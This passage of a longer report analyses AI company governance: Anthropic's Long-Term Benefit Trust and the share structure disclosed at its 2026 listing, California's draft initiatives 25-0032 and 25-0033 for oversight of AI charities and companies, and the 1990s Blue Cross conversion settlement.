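Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a purpose trust, which a Delaware statute permits. A purpose trust serves a stated aim, whereas an ordinary trust holds property for particular people, who can sue if the trustee misuses it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who drafted the design as the company's outside lawyers, gave the fullest early account of it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

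The trustees hold Class T stock, which is worth almost nothing as an investment but carries the right to elect and remove directors. They must use that power to see that Anthropic balances profit with its mission and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The directors owe nearly the same duty. Directors of OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast, must act in support of the mission. An Anthropic trustee who kept directors in office after they released a risky but very profitable model would probably not breach any duty.

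Anthropic gave its reasons for creating the trust in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which it published when it announced the arrangement. Customers and suppliers can bargain over price, but the public, which may suffer the worst effects of AI, has no contract to bargain over. Public benefit corporation law lets directors consider the public's interests but does not make them answer to the public. The trust was meant to add that accountability by creating "a different kind of stockholder". Anthropic wanted the trustees to deal with extreme events rather than daily business, for example by making sure that executives had a reason to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to release them.

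The trustees' power grew in stages. Anthropic's 2021 investment documents included an earlier version of the trust, a committee that was not due to elect a director until 2023. By then the company had replaced it with the trust, which would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The steps depended on dates and on how much money Anthropic had raised, and the trust was to elect a majority within four years. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post by a writer who obtained the charter from the state of Delaware, quotes one milestone, $6 billion in total funds, which counted only once the board had determined that the company had reached it. The board therefore had some say over when its own independence from investors would increase, although the fixed dates limited how long it could wait.

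### The trustees and the directors they choose

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, and Paul Christiano, then of the Alignment Research Center. Christiano has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

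Trustees serve one-year terms, and the serving trustees elect new ones, much as the board of a nonprofit hospital does. Before electing anyone, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but the company cannot veto their choice. Shah still chaired the trust in October 2026. Anthropic has announced later appointments, including those of Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and, in January 2026, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court (Anthropic, 2026). The newest member, according to Anthropic, is Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis.

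These trustees have reputations of their own, which should make them harder to push around, but none of the three made their name in AI safety research. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the company's stock-market filing closely, thought that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). That may be enough if the trustees' main job is to pick good directors, but their limited safety background is a weakness if they have to judge for themselves whether the directors were right about a model.

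The trustees gain nothing from the Class T stock if Anthropic prospers. Neither the company's announcement of the trust nor its lawyers' article discloses how much they are paid. A generous fee would matter somewhat because trustees come up for reappointment every year, but their fellow trustees decide whether they stay.

The trustees are entitled to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business, though neither document lists those actions. They may also ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. On paper, this right is much broader than anything California obtained from OpenAI in the 2025 agreement. Anthropic can refuse a request in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit to the trust. If managers use these exceptions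 too freely, the trustees can replace directors, a remedy few monitors have.

One of the trustees' choices for the board is Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as Anthropic announced. He sits on the board's safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Narasimhan has spent his career in an industry where regulators decide whether a product is safe enough to sell, which is useful experience for the committee. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, warmly praised Narasimhan's appointment, so it doesn't show whether the trustees would choose someone management opposed.

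### What the stock-market listing disclosed

Anthropic disclosed much more about the trust on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Its shares began trading on 19 November. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

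The company now has five classes of stock, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* described:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | General matters, one vote a share |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | General matters, with 50.1 per cent of the vote |
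| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing Class T directors |

Class E, F and T shares carry no economic rights. A majority of the seven co-founders decides how to vote the single Class F share, according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reported that Anthropic told investors this structure had no direct precedent among public companies, and that the interests of the trust and the founders might differ from those of other shareholders.

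Press accounts differ on how firmly the trust controls the board. The Tech Portal reported that the Class T share elects four of the seven directors. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which condenses an Associated Press story, reported that the trust elects only three directors outright and nominates a fourth, who cannot join or leave the board without the consent of the board's nominating committee. Both accounts can be correct if the fourth seat formally belongs to Class T but is subject to this consent requirement.

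The condition matters because the fourth director could break a tie between the trust's three directors and the founders' three. Head Topics added that the founders are likely to control the nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carried a Reuters report on the filing, partly supports this. Stock-exchange rules normally require such a committee to be independent, but they exempt a "controlled company", which Anthropic is because the trust can elect most of its board. The company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. If both reports are right, the trust's control of the board legally allows a co-founder to have a say over the trust's fourth director.

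The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves. They would need a majority of the board, though they could remove directors who refused. They would also face the kind of pressure from employees with shares to lose that helped bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI in 2023.

The founders' special Class F share will end when most of them have left. The directors will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic until that point and the trust to run it afterward. On this reading, the trust is partly a succession plan, and it would have the most power after the people who wrote the mission have left.

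### Who checks the trustees

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue the trustees, so someone else needs that right. Morley and colleagues report that the trust agreement gives it to the company and to groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough share of Anthropic for long enough, but they do not give the percentage or the period. A minimum period would at least stop a hostile investor from buying shares and immediately suing the trustees.

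The company and its stockholders can enforce the trust, but neither represents the public. Both would have an obvious reason to sue trustees who were too strict, for example by replacing directors who wanted to release a profitable model. But if the trustees did nothing while the company neglected its mission, managers would have no complaint, and few investors would spend money to demand more caution. Enforcement is therefore much more likely to restrain the trustees than to make them act. The public's only protection against idle trustees is the trustees' own conscience and concern for their reputations.

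The agreement also set out three ways to change the trust itself. The trustees can agree on amendments with the stockholders. Until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, the trustees could also agree on them with the directors. The third route drew criticism because a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees. Morley and colleagues called this "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust's power grew.

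*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, made the main case against the trust while its terms were still private. Anthropic cited the trust as a reason to believe the company would put safety ahead of profit, but stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and nobody outside knew how many votes that would take. The post argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. This was a fair complaint about the evidence, because a threshold of 95 per cent would have made the stockholders' power almost unusable, while one of 60 per cent might have let a few large investors end the trust.

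When Anthropic announced the trust, it argued that lawyers rarely get a new structure right on the first attempt, so it wanted a way to repair this one. It expected to make most changes by agreement with the trustees, and it called the trust an experiment that it was "not yet ready to hold... out as an example to emulate". This is a reasonable argument for being able to amend the trust, but it does not explain why the company should be able to do so without the trustees' consent, except that the trustees themselves might be the problem. Investors who had put in billions would want some protection against that, and the company might not have raised the money without it.

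The 2026 filing changed the debate by disclosing terms for dissolving the trust. Dissolution would require the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). In June, Fortune (2026) had reported that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. If both accounts are accurate, the listing made the trust safer from outside investors and gave the co-founders the most power over its survival. Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion, but they could not abolish the trust if even one co-founder objected.

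Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a fight over whether to delay a model for more safety tests, the founders and employees could "ally against the trustee" and neutralise its control. Mowshowitz read the filing the same way. Both described the founders as needing the employees, which suggests that the founders' 50.1 per cent of the general vote would not win the shareholder vote alone, although NPR's short description does not settle this.

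The founders and employees also have large financial stakes in Anthropic. NPR reported that each co-founder's holding is worth more than $20 billion and that the company's 5,300 employees together hold an estimated $232 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which would still leave each of them with more than $4 billion. Anthropic deliberately chose trustees with no financial interest in the company, but it gave people with very large interests the means to remove them.

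Needing seven signatures is a real obstacle, however. A founder who sided with the trustees in a dispute over safety could save the trust by refusing to sign, and the seven left OpenAI together partly because they cared about these questions. Tallarita's scenario requires all of them to agree that the trustees are wrong. The founders might be right, but an outside monitor is most useful when everyone inside a company shares a mistaken view, which is also when all seven would be most likely to sign.

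### The trust compared with an attorney general

Anthropic's trustees can remove a director because they have lost confidence in that person's judgment, without proving a breach of duty, showing harm, or persuading a judge. An attorney general has no such power over OpenAI. California's Rob Bonta had to ask a court to order changes at the company, and he did so only after the Hugging Face attack. The trustees can also use their right to information before anything has gone wrong, and they would not need a suspicion to make a request.

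An attorney general can issue subpoenas, sue in public and seek penalties, and the company cannot vote to abolish the office. The office's authority does not depend on the board's goodwill or on an agreement the founders helped write. Much of this applies to Anthropic, because Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI does not depend on OpenAI being controlled by a charity.

An attorney general has no legal claim concerning Anthropic's mission. California and Delaware had a say in OpenAI's restructuring because it involved a charity's assets, whereas Anthropic's investors put their money into a business from the start. If Anthropic's founders and shareholders lawfully dissolved the trust, a state official would have no equivalent of the 2025 OpenAI agreement to enforce. Some Californians proposed a state commission that would also have covered companies like Anthropic.

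OpenAI's protections can weaken as well. One observer told Fortune that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made it harder to go public at a good price. But OpenAI would have to persuade two public officials, who would have to defend the decision to voters. At Anthropic, the equivalent decision would belong to seven founders and to shareholders who might profit from it.

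Listing on a national exchange gave Anthropic's small investors one new power. Holders of $2 million of stock, about 24,000 shares at the offer price, can now sue over how the directors balance profit and mission. The trust itself probably could not, since its single share has no economic value. The investors would still face a legal test that is lenient toward directors, and they cannot choose who sits on the board. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, complained that the structure keeps "full power in the hands of the seven founders" and gives the public no route through shareholder activism, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic's massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*. He overstates the founders' power, since the trust chooses at least three directors without them. But he is right that a pension fund worried about safety could not vote out any of Anthropic's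 directors.

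## Proposals for a state oversight board

Dorff and Whitmer proposed a commission of AI experts to enforce OpenAI's mission but did not say who would appoint or fund it. The company's certificate of incorporation could have given the commission its powers. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaigners' letter that Dorff and Whitmer also signed, had called for an enforcement regime in the certificate. It noted that Delaware law allows a certificate to contain any provision on running the company that does not conflict with state law.

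A commission created this way would exist by the company's consent, so nobody could object that another state's government was interfering. But OpenAI had little reason to consent once it no longer needed the two officials' approval, and the restructuring closed in October 2025 without a commission. After that, creating one would require a new law.

In California, anyone may draft a statute, and it goes to a public vote if enough registered voters sign a petition for it. On 1 December 2025, Poornima Ramarao and Alexander Oldham each filed a draft that would have set up a state body to check whether organisations kept their promises to the public. Ramarao's measure (initiative 25-0032) covered research charities that had turned into businesses, and Oldham's (25-0033) covered AI companies that had chosen a legal form with a public purpose.

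### How initiative 25-0032 changed

Ramarao is the mother of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI employee who died in November 2024. She filed the measure with the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025). Five weeks later she replaced the text. The December column below is based on Ballotpedia's summary in *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*, and the January column is based on the new text, Ramarao's *California Charitable Fraud Prevention Act* (2026).

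| | December 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Charitable Research Oversight Board, within the state's Department of Justice | Charitable Trust Oversight Board, a separate state agency |
| Members | Seven to nine, including a Nobel laureate, two professors, three authors of proposals on how the charities could best fulfil their missions, and up to two former employees of a regulated organisation | Seven, whom five state officials appoint |
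| Who falls under it | Research charities with a stated mission to benefit humanity or the public and assets above $1 billion | Research charities that convert or pass substantial assets to a company, and the companies that receive them |
| Past conversions | The board could reverse any since 1 January 2024 | The board could reverse none, though a court could undo a transaction that broke the new law |

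The most drastic provision of the December text was the power to reverse conversions, which would have applied from a date early enough to cover OpenAI's restructuring. Under the January text, a judge could rescind only transactions "undertaken in violation of this chapter". OpenAI's restructuring could hardly have violated the chapter, since it was completed before the chapter existed. The revised measure would therefore have policed the new structure rather than undone it. The change was probably wise, since Microsoft and the employees already held shares in the new company and would have fought any attempt to take them back.

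The January text also covered many more organisations. It had no $1 billion threshold and did not require a mission to benefit humanity. A tax-exempt charity would count if it did research, had either registered with California's attorney general or held assets in the state, and then passed "substantial assets" to a business. The board was designed with OpenAI in mind, but it might also have overseen a medical institute that sold its patents to a drug company.

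### Who would sit on the board

The governor and the attorney general would each appoint two members, and the secretary of state, the controller and the treasurer one each. A nine-member committee would draw up a public list of at least 30 candidates, and the officials would choose mainly from that list. The University of California's Academic Senate would pick three of the committee's members from California universities, and the State Bar would pick three experts in fields such as charity law and fiduciary duties. The last three would come from organisations working on AI safety or technology ethics, through a process the attorney general would design in consultation with them.

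Candidates would need expertise in a relevant field, which could range from machine learning to philosophy. They could not work for, or have a material financial relationship with, a regulated organisation or any of its significant competitors, customers, suppliers or investors. They also could not have been directors, officers or employees of a regulated organisation in the past five years.

The December draft had reserved seats for former employees, but the five-year rule bars them from the board until five years after they leave. A researcher who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 over safety could not join until 2029. The rule protects the board from the accusation that its members bear a grudge, but it also excludes the people who best know what to investigate. The rule does not apply to the board's staff and consultants, so a former insider could still investigate in one of those roles.

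An official could appoint someone not on the list if that person met the same qualifications and the official explained the choice in writing. If an official left a seat empty for 120 days, the committee could nominate someone, who would take the seat unless the official objected within 30 days.

### What the board could ask of OpenAI

At least three-quarters of the directors of a charity that controls a company would have to pass a seven-condition test of independence. An independent director could not have worked for the company or sat on its board in the past three years, could not have a material financial relationship with it, and could not have gained the seat through a recommendation from one of its executives.

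The OpenAI Foundation would have had to replace almost its whole board. Nine of its eleven directors would need to be independent, but nine are dual directors. Resigning from the company would not help, because the three-year rule would still disqualify them. The drafting is also careless. One clause allows a single dual director who passes the independence test, but nobody on the company's board can pass it, so the exception could never apply. One section gives existing charities eighteen months to comply, and another gives them twelve.

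The measure's most original idea is to treat control of a company as charitable property. Under the 2025 agreement, the Foundation's board can give up its special shares after 21 days' notice to California. Ramarao's text would treat the right to appoint directors, veto decisions or attend board meetings like a charity's buildings or endowment. The Foundation would need a judge's approval to give up, transfer or dilute such a right, and the judge would have to find that the change was consistent with the mission and in the public's best interests. Any disposal without approval would be void.

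This rule would have closed the largest gap in the 2025 agreement, but it is broad. Control rights include share ownership that carries "governance authority", and a charity can dilute them by letting the company issue new securities. OpenAI might have needed a judge's permission for an ordinary funding round, and very likely would have needed it to go public.

Another rule could have weakened the Foundation in an emergency by requiring it to give the board 60 days' written notice before appointing or removing a director of either body, or before "exercising or waiving any veto, consent, or approval right". The Safety and Security Committee's power over releases is an approval right. Read literally, the rule would make the committee wait 60 days before it could stop a dangerous model, and the board could extend the wait by another 60 days. The drafters presumably wanted to catch a charity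 that was quietly giving in to its company, but the rule would also apply when the charity opposed the company.

The board would also decide what each organisation's promises to the public require in practice. These promises would include founding documents, commitments to the attorney general, fundraising appeals and any "written public statements" about public benefit. A blog post could become binding, which might lead companies to promise less. Anyone, including the company, could submit a proposal, and the board would have to give written reasons for its choice. If the company's proposal was about as good as the best alternative, the board would have to adopt the company's. A company could object that a standard was not feasible, but it would have to prove this, and a loss of profit would not be enough.

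An organisation would need the board to certify each year that it was in substantial compliance. Companies developing what the text calls transformative technology would also need the board's approval before they materially expanded their capabilities, for example by training a much more powerful system, releasing a system to far more people or acquiring far more computing power. The board would normally have 90 days to decide. If the company had a valid certificate, the board could refuse only on grounds listed in the text, but these include the broad ground that the expansion "would not be in the public interest".

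The approval rule would have applied to training and testing as well as release, and the Hugging Face attack happened during testing. Companies would also have had to report incidents and near-misses to the board every year. An annual report might arrive months after an incident, but the board could also have issued subpoenas, as the California Attorney General did after the attack. It would also have run a confidential channel for employees who wanted to report something sooner. In an emergency, five of the seven members could have ordered a company to halt an activity for ten days, and a judge would have had to approve any extension.

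### Penalties, private lawsuits and the recapture fee

Unlike the 2025 agreement, Ramarao's text has a long list of penalties, from $25,000 a month for a missing report to $5 million for each breach of an agreement with the attorney general and $20 million for evasion or charitable fraud. These sums would be small for a company of OpenAI's size. But a company that expanded its capabilities without approval would also have to hand over any commercial benefit it gained, which could be billions of dollars for a successful model.

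The rules on who could sue would have changed even more. Any California resident could bring a case, as could donors, current and former employees, and anyone "who would benefit" if the organisation kept its promises. For OpenAI, whose mission is to benefit all of humanity, that includes everyone. A plaintiff would have to give 60 days' notice and stand aside if the board or the attorney general was already pursuing the same violation. Successful plaintiffs would keep 25 to 50 per cent of the money recovered, or $5 million to $10 million of a $20 million penalty. A company that won could reclaim its legal costs only if the case had been frivolous or unfounded. These terms would give people a financial reason to sue on humanity's behalf, but they would also invite the harassing lawsuits that California's Supreme Court wanted to prevent in *Holt*. The text sets no time limit for these cases,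 so the ordinary limits, which defeated Musk, would presumably have applied.

Directors of the charity would be personally liable for breaching their duties, and the company could not reimburse them. A court would presume a breach if the company had acted against the mission and the director had failed to use the charity's powers to stop it. The director would need clear and convincing evidence to rebut the presumption. Personal liability would give directors a strong reason to use their powers. But the Foundation would have needed at least seven new independent directors, and many suitable people would refuse a part-time post that put their savings at risk.

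The heaviest sanction is the "Charitable Asset Recapture Fee". It would be due if, for example, a charity gave up control without a judge's approval, a company broke its agreement with the attorney general and did not fix the breach, or an organisation lost its certificate and failed to regain it within a year. The fee would be at least the full market value of the charitable assets, including technology derived from the charity's work. For OpenAI, that would be at least the Foundation's stake of nearly $200 billion, and possibly much more. The money would go into a state fund for purposes that matched the original mission, and the board would decide on those purposes with the attorney general's approval. Members who revoked a certificate could therefore later help decide how to spend the proceeds. That is an odd interest to give an oversight board, even though it would not be a personal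 one. A sanction this large may also deter less than it appears to, because a court would look hard for reasons not to impose it.

### Initiative 25-0033 and the fate of both measures

Oldham's measure would have covered a narrow group of very large AI companies. The fullest account is *A.G. File No. 2025-033* (2026), a review by the California Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser. Each company would file a plan describing how it would meet its commitments to the public, keep its systems safe and under human oversight, and avoid concentrating power. A seven-member Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission would approve or reject the plan. It would also run an annual public competition for better ideas and compare the companies' plans with the results.

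The penalties were harsher than Ramarao's, starting at 5 per cent of a company's annual gross revenue and rising to as much as 100 per cent if it left a violation uncorrected. Executives could face five years in prison for offences such as wilfully expanding a system's capabilities without permission. A charge of 1 to 2 per cent of each company's gross revenue in California would fund the commission.

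The measure would have applied only to companies with public benefit or nonprofit status. A company that had promised to serve the public could have lost a year's revenue for failing to, while Google and Meta, whose legal form includes no such promise, would have been exempt. This would have given covered companies a strong reason to change their legal form if they could. It is also unclear whether the measure would have covered OpenAI Group and Anthropic, its obvious targets. Both are incorporated in Delaware, and the official summary that voters would have seen, the California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Public Benefit Corporations and Nonprofits* (2026), refers to companies incorporated as public benefit corporations or nonprofits "under California law".

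SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026) reports that Oldham told Politico he was a "nobody" who had worked in his family's boat-chartering business and had written his proposals without lawyers, but with some help from chatbots. OpenAI asked the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's campaign and lobbying regulator, to look into his links with the technology industry. It also questioned whether he was connected to the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, whose measure was filed on the same day. Oldham said he had never heard of the coalition, and Anthropic denied involvement. He withdrew in late February 2026, about three weeks after the state cleared his measure for signature gathering.

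OpenAI had already complained to the same regulator about the coalition in 2025. It alleged that the group had broken lobbying rules while supporting a bill that could have hindered the restructuring, and that the group had hidden ties to Musk, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025). The coalition's campaign website carried an open letter asking for money from Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and other wealthy people. A group that Musk secretly backed would have had little need to ask him publicly for money, though the letter may also have been meant to conceal his support. Neither complaint proves the alleged ties, but voters deciding whether to create an independent monitor have a fair interest in knowing whether a rival company is paying for the campaign.

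Ramarao's measure outlasted Oldham's. The attorney general gave it an official title on 4 February, and the California Secretary of State announced that Ramarao could start collecting the 546,651 signatures it needed. The state had to verify them by 25 June for the measure to appear on the November ballot, and it recommended that campaigns submit signatures by 17 April. Meeting the April date would have required about 7,600 valid signatures a day for 72 days. At the 2024 average of $15.08 per required signature, the signature campaign would have cost about $8.2 million.

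It is unclear whether the coalition ever submitted a petition. It most likely fell short, though this is an inference from the cost and the calendar, not from an official announcement. Even if the measure had reached the ballot, it might have been voided. OpenAI had filed its own initiative on chatbots and children, with a clause that would have voided any other AI safety measure on the ballot that received fewer votes. That clause could have cancelled the oversight board if a court agreed that the board counted as an AI safety measure.

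### Cost

The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026) estimated that Ramarao's measure would cost the state millions to tens of millions of dollars a year, and possibly the low hundreds of millions. The range is wide because nobody knew how many organisations the board would regulate or how many private lawsuits would follow. The corresponding estimate for Oldham's commission was tens of millions. The office added that California companies might change their operations in response, which could affect tax revenue.

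Supporters could reply that fees and penalties would cover most of the cost after a start-up period funded by taxpayers. This income would have eased the staff shortage that limits the attorney general's office. But the text caps combined yearly registration and certification fees at $350,000. If OpenAI were one of only a few regulated organisations, the board would have had to depend on a separate oversight fee, which has no fixed cap, or on penalties. Relying on penalties would give the board a reason to find violations.

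### A mission too vague to enforce

A company can fairly object that nobody knows what "benefits all of humanity" requires, so a board with the power to interpret the phrase could demand almost anything. Ramarao's ten-part definition of "safety and security" strengthens the objection. It covers physical safety, economic security, democratic institutions, privacy, discrimination, the environment, human autonomy and dignity, concentration of power, national security, and any other consideration necessary to achieve the mission. The board could refuse a new model that posed "unacceptable risks" under any of these headings, so it could block one because it would put people out of work or because of the electricity needed to train it.

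The text does limit the board's standards, which must be reasonably necessary to fulfil the organisation's own promises, explained in writing, and open to court review. The proposal can also be defended on principle, because OpenAI chose these words and somebody has to interpret them. At present OpenAI's directors do so in private, and most of them also owe duties to the company.

OpenAI's Charter, a set of principles that the 2025 agreement requires OpenAI to follow, is more specific than the company's mission statement. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain explained that this commitment does not legally bind the company because it is not in the certificate of incorporation. Under Ramarao's text, it could have been binding as a written public statement. A board enforcing only this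 promise would have had a clearer job than one applying ten headings, but it would still have had to judge which rivals were safety-conscious and how close to AGI they had to be. The Charter also lists technical leadership among its principles, which is in tension with this commitment.

Dorff and Whitmer had wanted OpenAI to state in its certificate what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone, but nobody required it to. Such a statement seems a better starting point than a statutory list, because a monitor could then hold the company to its own definition.

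### California's power over a Delaware company

The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group are both Delaware corporations. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to questions about directors' duties and who may choose directors. A California law governing who can sit on the Foundation's board conflicts with that doctrine.

Ramarao's text treats the charitable trust as attached to the assets, whatever kind of corporation holds them, and claims to use only the state's traditional power to protect charitable property. It would give the force of a statute to the 2025 agreement OpenAI signed, which already sends disputes to a San Francisco court. Before approving any future conversion, the attorney general would have to require the charity to accept the new law, the jurisdiction of California's courts and the recapture fee.

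The last of these is the strongest, because a company that has consented cannot easily object to the state's jurisdiction. But it came too late for OpenAI, which had finished converting and had never agreed to the fee or the three-quarters rule. Under the text, a regulated organisation "shall agree to pay" the fee, but nothing specifies what happens if it refuses. OpenAI could also have argued that California was rewriting the bargain it had made in October 2025. The text defines a "California Nexus", with thresholds for employees, revenue and assets, but does not use it to decide which organisations the law covers. The law would therefore have covered a company with no presence in California if it had received more than $100 million in assets from a research charity registered there.

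The Legislative Analyst's Office thought it unclear whether the state and federal constitutions would allow every provision, but did not say which ones were doubtful. The drafters seem to have expected some losses, because the text lists what would survive if a court struck down the independence rule, the recapture fee, private lawsuits, the capability reviews or the application to past conversions. If a court had struck down all five, California would still have had a board that set standards, collected reports, issued certificates and referred breaches to the attorney general. I think this reduced version would have had a much better chance in court, and the public would still have learned far more from it than from the 2025 agreement.

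### Political appointments

All five appointing officials are elected statewide. AI companies can spend heavily on elections, and a governor who wants to keep OpenAI in California, or to be seen punishing it, could choose board members accordingly. The attorney general would have the most influence. Besides appointing two members, the attorney general would have a say in choosing three of the nine people on the vetting committee, could remove any board member for cause, and would decide whether to bring the enforcement cases the board referred.

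Ramarao's text addresses much of the risk of capture. Officials could not dismiss members over their votes, and removed members could appeal to a court. Terms would be staggered, and members could not take money from a regulated organisation for three years after leaving. The governor's and attorney general's appointees would together hold a majority of four, but adopting a standard, revoking a certificate or issuing an emergency order would require five votes. The appointees of at least three officials would therefore have to agree. The 2025 agreement leaves California's side of the supervision to one elected official, so the board would probably have been harder to capture than the present arrangement.

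The vetting committee could also be biased against the companies. Organisations concerned with AI safety and existential risk would supply a third of its members, and some of them campaign against the businesses that the board would regulate. The committee could not force an official to appoint anyone on its list, but it would decide who was on it.

The more serious weakness is probably the budget. The board's fees and penalties would go into a state fund, and the board could spend them only after the legislature appropriated the money. Weakening the board by amendment would take a two-thirds vote in both houses and the governor's signature, and the text prohibits amendments that gut its main powers. But the legislature could still appropriate too little for the board to do its work.

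## Moving the assets to a separate charity

A state board would have supervised the people who run OpenAI's charity. A more drastic remedy is to transfer the charity's assets to a new charity with its own board. In the 1990s California officials secured such a settlement from Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that had moved most of its private insurance business into a for-profit company called WellPoint. In 2025 a group of California charities asked the state's attorney general to do the same with OpenAI.

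### Blue Cross's first offer

In 1992 Blue Cross proposed to sell some of WellPoint's shares to the public and keep the rest. Mostly the same people would run both organisations. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that senior Blue Cross executives would fill five of the nine seats on WellPoint's board, and that only three directors would have no previous ties to Blue Cross. In February 1993 Blue Cross sold 18 per cent of WellPoint for $517 million.

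Under California law, a nonprofit that became a business had to give charity its full value over time, to repay the public for years of tax exemption. Health Net, another health plan, had converted in 1992 and promised $300 million over 15 years to a new charity, the California Wellness Foundation. Blue Cross said it had not converted, because it was still a nonprofit and owned most of WellPoint. Even its critics in the legislature thought it was legally correct. Senator Frank Hill, who helped negotiate with the insurer, said the share sale was clearly legal but "just wasn't right", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Agrees to Pay $100 Million to Charity* (1993).

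Phillip Isenberg, a state assemblyman, sponsored a bill that would have made Blue Cross pay anyway. In August 1993 the insurer agreed to give health programmes $5 million a year for 20 years, in return for lawmakers dropping the parts of the bill that applied to it retroactively. At the price investors had just paid, Blue Cross's remaining stake was worth about $2.4 billion, so the promised total of $100 million was about 4 per cent of its value.

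### From $100 million to $3.2 billion

Gary Mendoza, whom the governor appointed corporations commissioner in 1993, did not accept the figure. He hired independent consultants to advise him on the company's value and how the resulting charities should work, according to Consumer Reports (2013). The magazine's publisher, Consumers Union, was not neutral, having been the most outspoken critic of Blue Cross's proposals, but newspaper reports from the 1990s largely agree with this account. Critics also accused Blue Cross of trying to keep control of the new charity and use it to promote its own managed-care business.

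Mendoza had some leverage because he could block a merger that Blue Cross wanted between WellPoint and Health Systems International, the parent of Health Net. In September 1995 he approved the merger together with a $3.2 billion plan for two charities (Los Angeles Times, *Blue Cross Proposal to Create $3.2-Billion Foundation Gets State OK*, 1995). One charity would make grants and start with $1.2 billion in shares. The other would hold $2 billion in shares, sell them gradually, and pass 80 per cent of the proceeds to the grantmaker. The grantmaker would have eleven new directors and nine from Blue Cross. Three of the shareholding charity's six directors would have no Blue Cross ties, and Mendoza's department could reject six nominees across the two boards.

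Judith Bell of Consumers Union called the result "basically a victory", since Blue Cross had at first said it owed nothing. But the charities' money depended on a merger, which collapsed on 14 December after the two chief executives fell out, partly over management roles and pay. By then, the plan was to give the charities $1 billion in cash and about $2.3 billion in shares of the merged company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Giants' Deal Off*. Mendoza insisted that Blue Cross still had to meet its obligation, and Isenberg urged him and the attorney general to sue for the full $3.3 billion if necessary.

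The California Wellness Foundation was an early example of a charity with a large stake in a company and no say in how managers ran it. The foundation was the largest shareholder in Health Systems, but its shares carried no votes. John Van de Kamp, a former attorney general who represented the foundation, could only complain that the public interest was "the major loser".

In February 1996 WellPoint and Blue Cross agreed on a restructuring that did not need a merger partner. The Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996) reported that the restructuring would endow the two charities with about $3 billion, and that regulators had required Blue Cross to dedicate its whole 80 per cent stake to charity. Both were founded that year. The California Endowment became a private grantmaking foundation, and an executive search consortium helped choose its board, according to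 Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004). The California HealthCare Foundation, a nonprofit in a different tax category, held a large block of WellPoint shares.

The North Carolina General Assembly's *Hospital, Medical, and Dental Service Corporation Charter Conversion Study Commission* (1998) compared several states' Blue Cross conversions while legislators were considering what to do about the state's own Blue Cross. It estimated that California had secured the full market value, about $3.3 billion, apart from a portion that had changed hands earlier. Georgia had let its Blue Cross convert without setting anything aside, although critics estimated the assets at $400 million. Virginia got $175 million from an insurer worth perhaps $1 billion to $1.5 billion. Nevada received only $1.5 million, according to *Governing*, because its regulators had not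 valued the plan before its assets left the state. Charity law was similar across much of the country, so a good deal of the difference probably came from whether officials insisted on a valuation and campaigners kept pressing them.

### What the foundations could make WellPoint do

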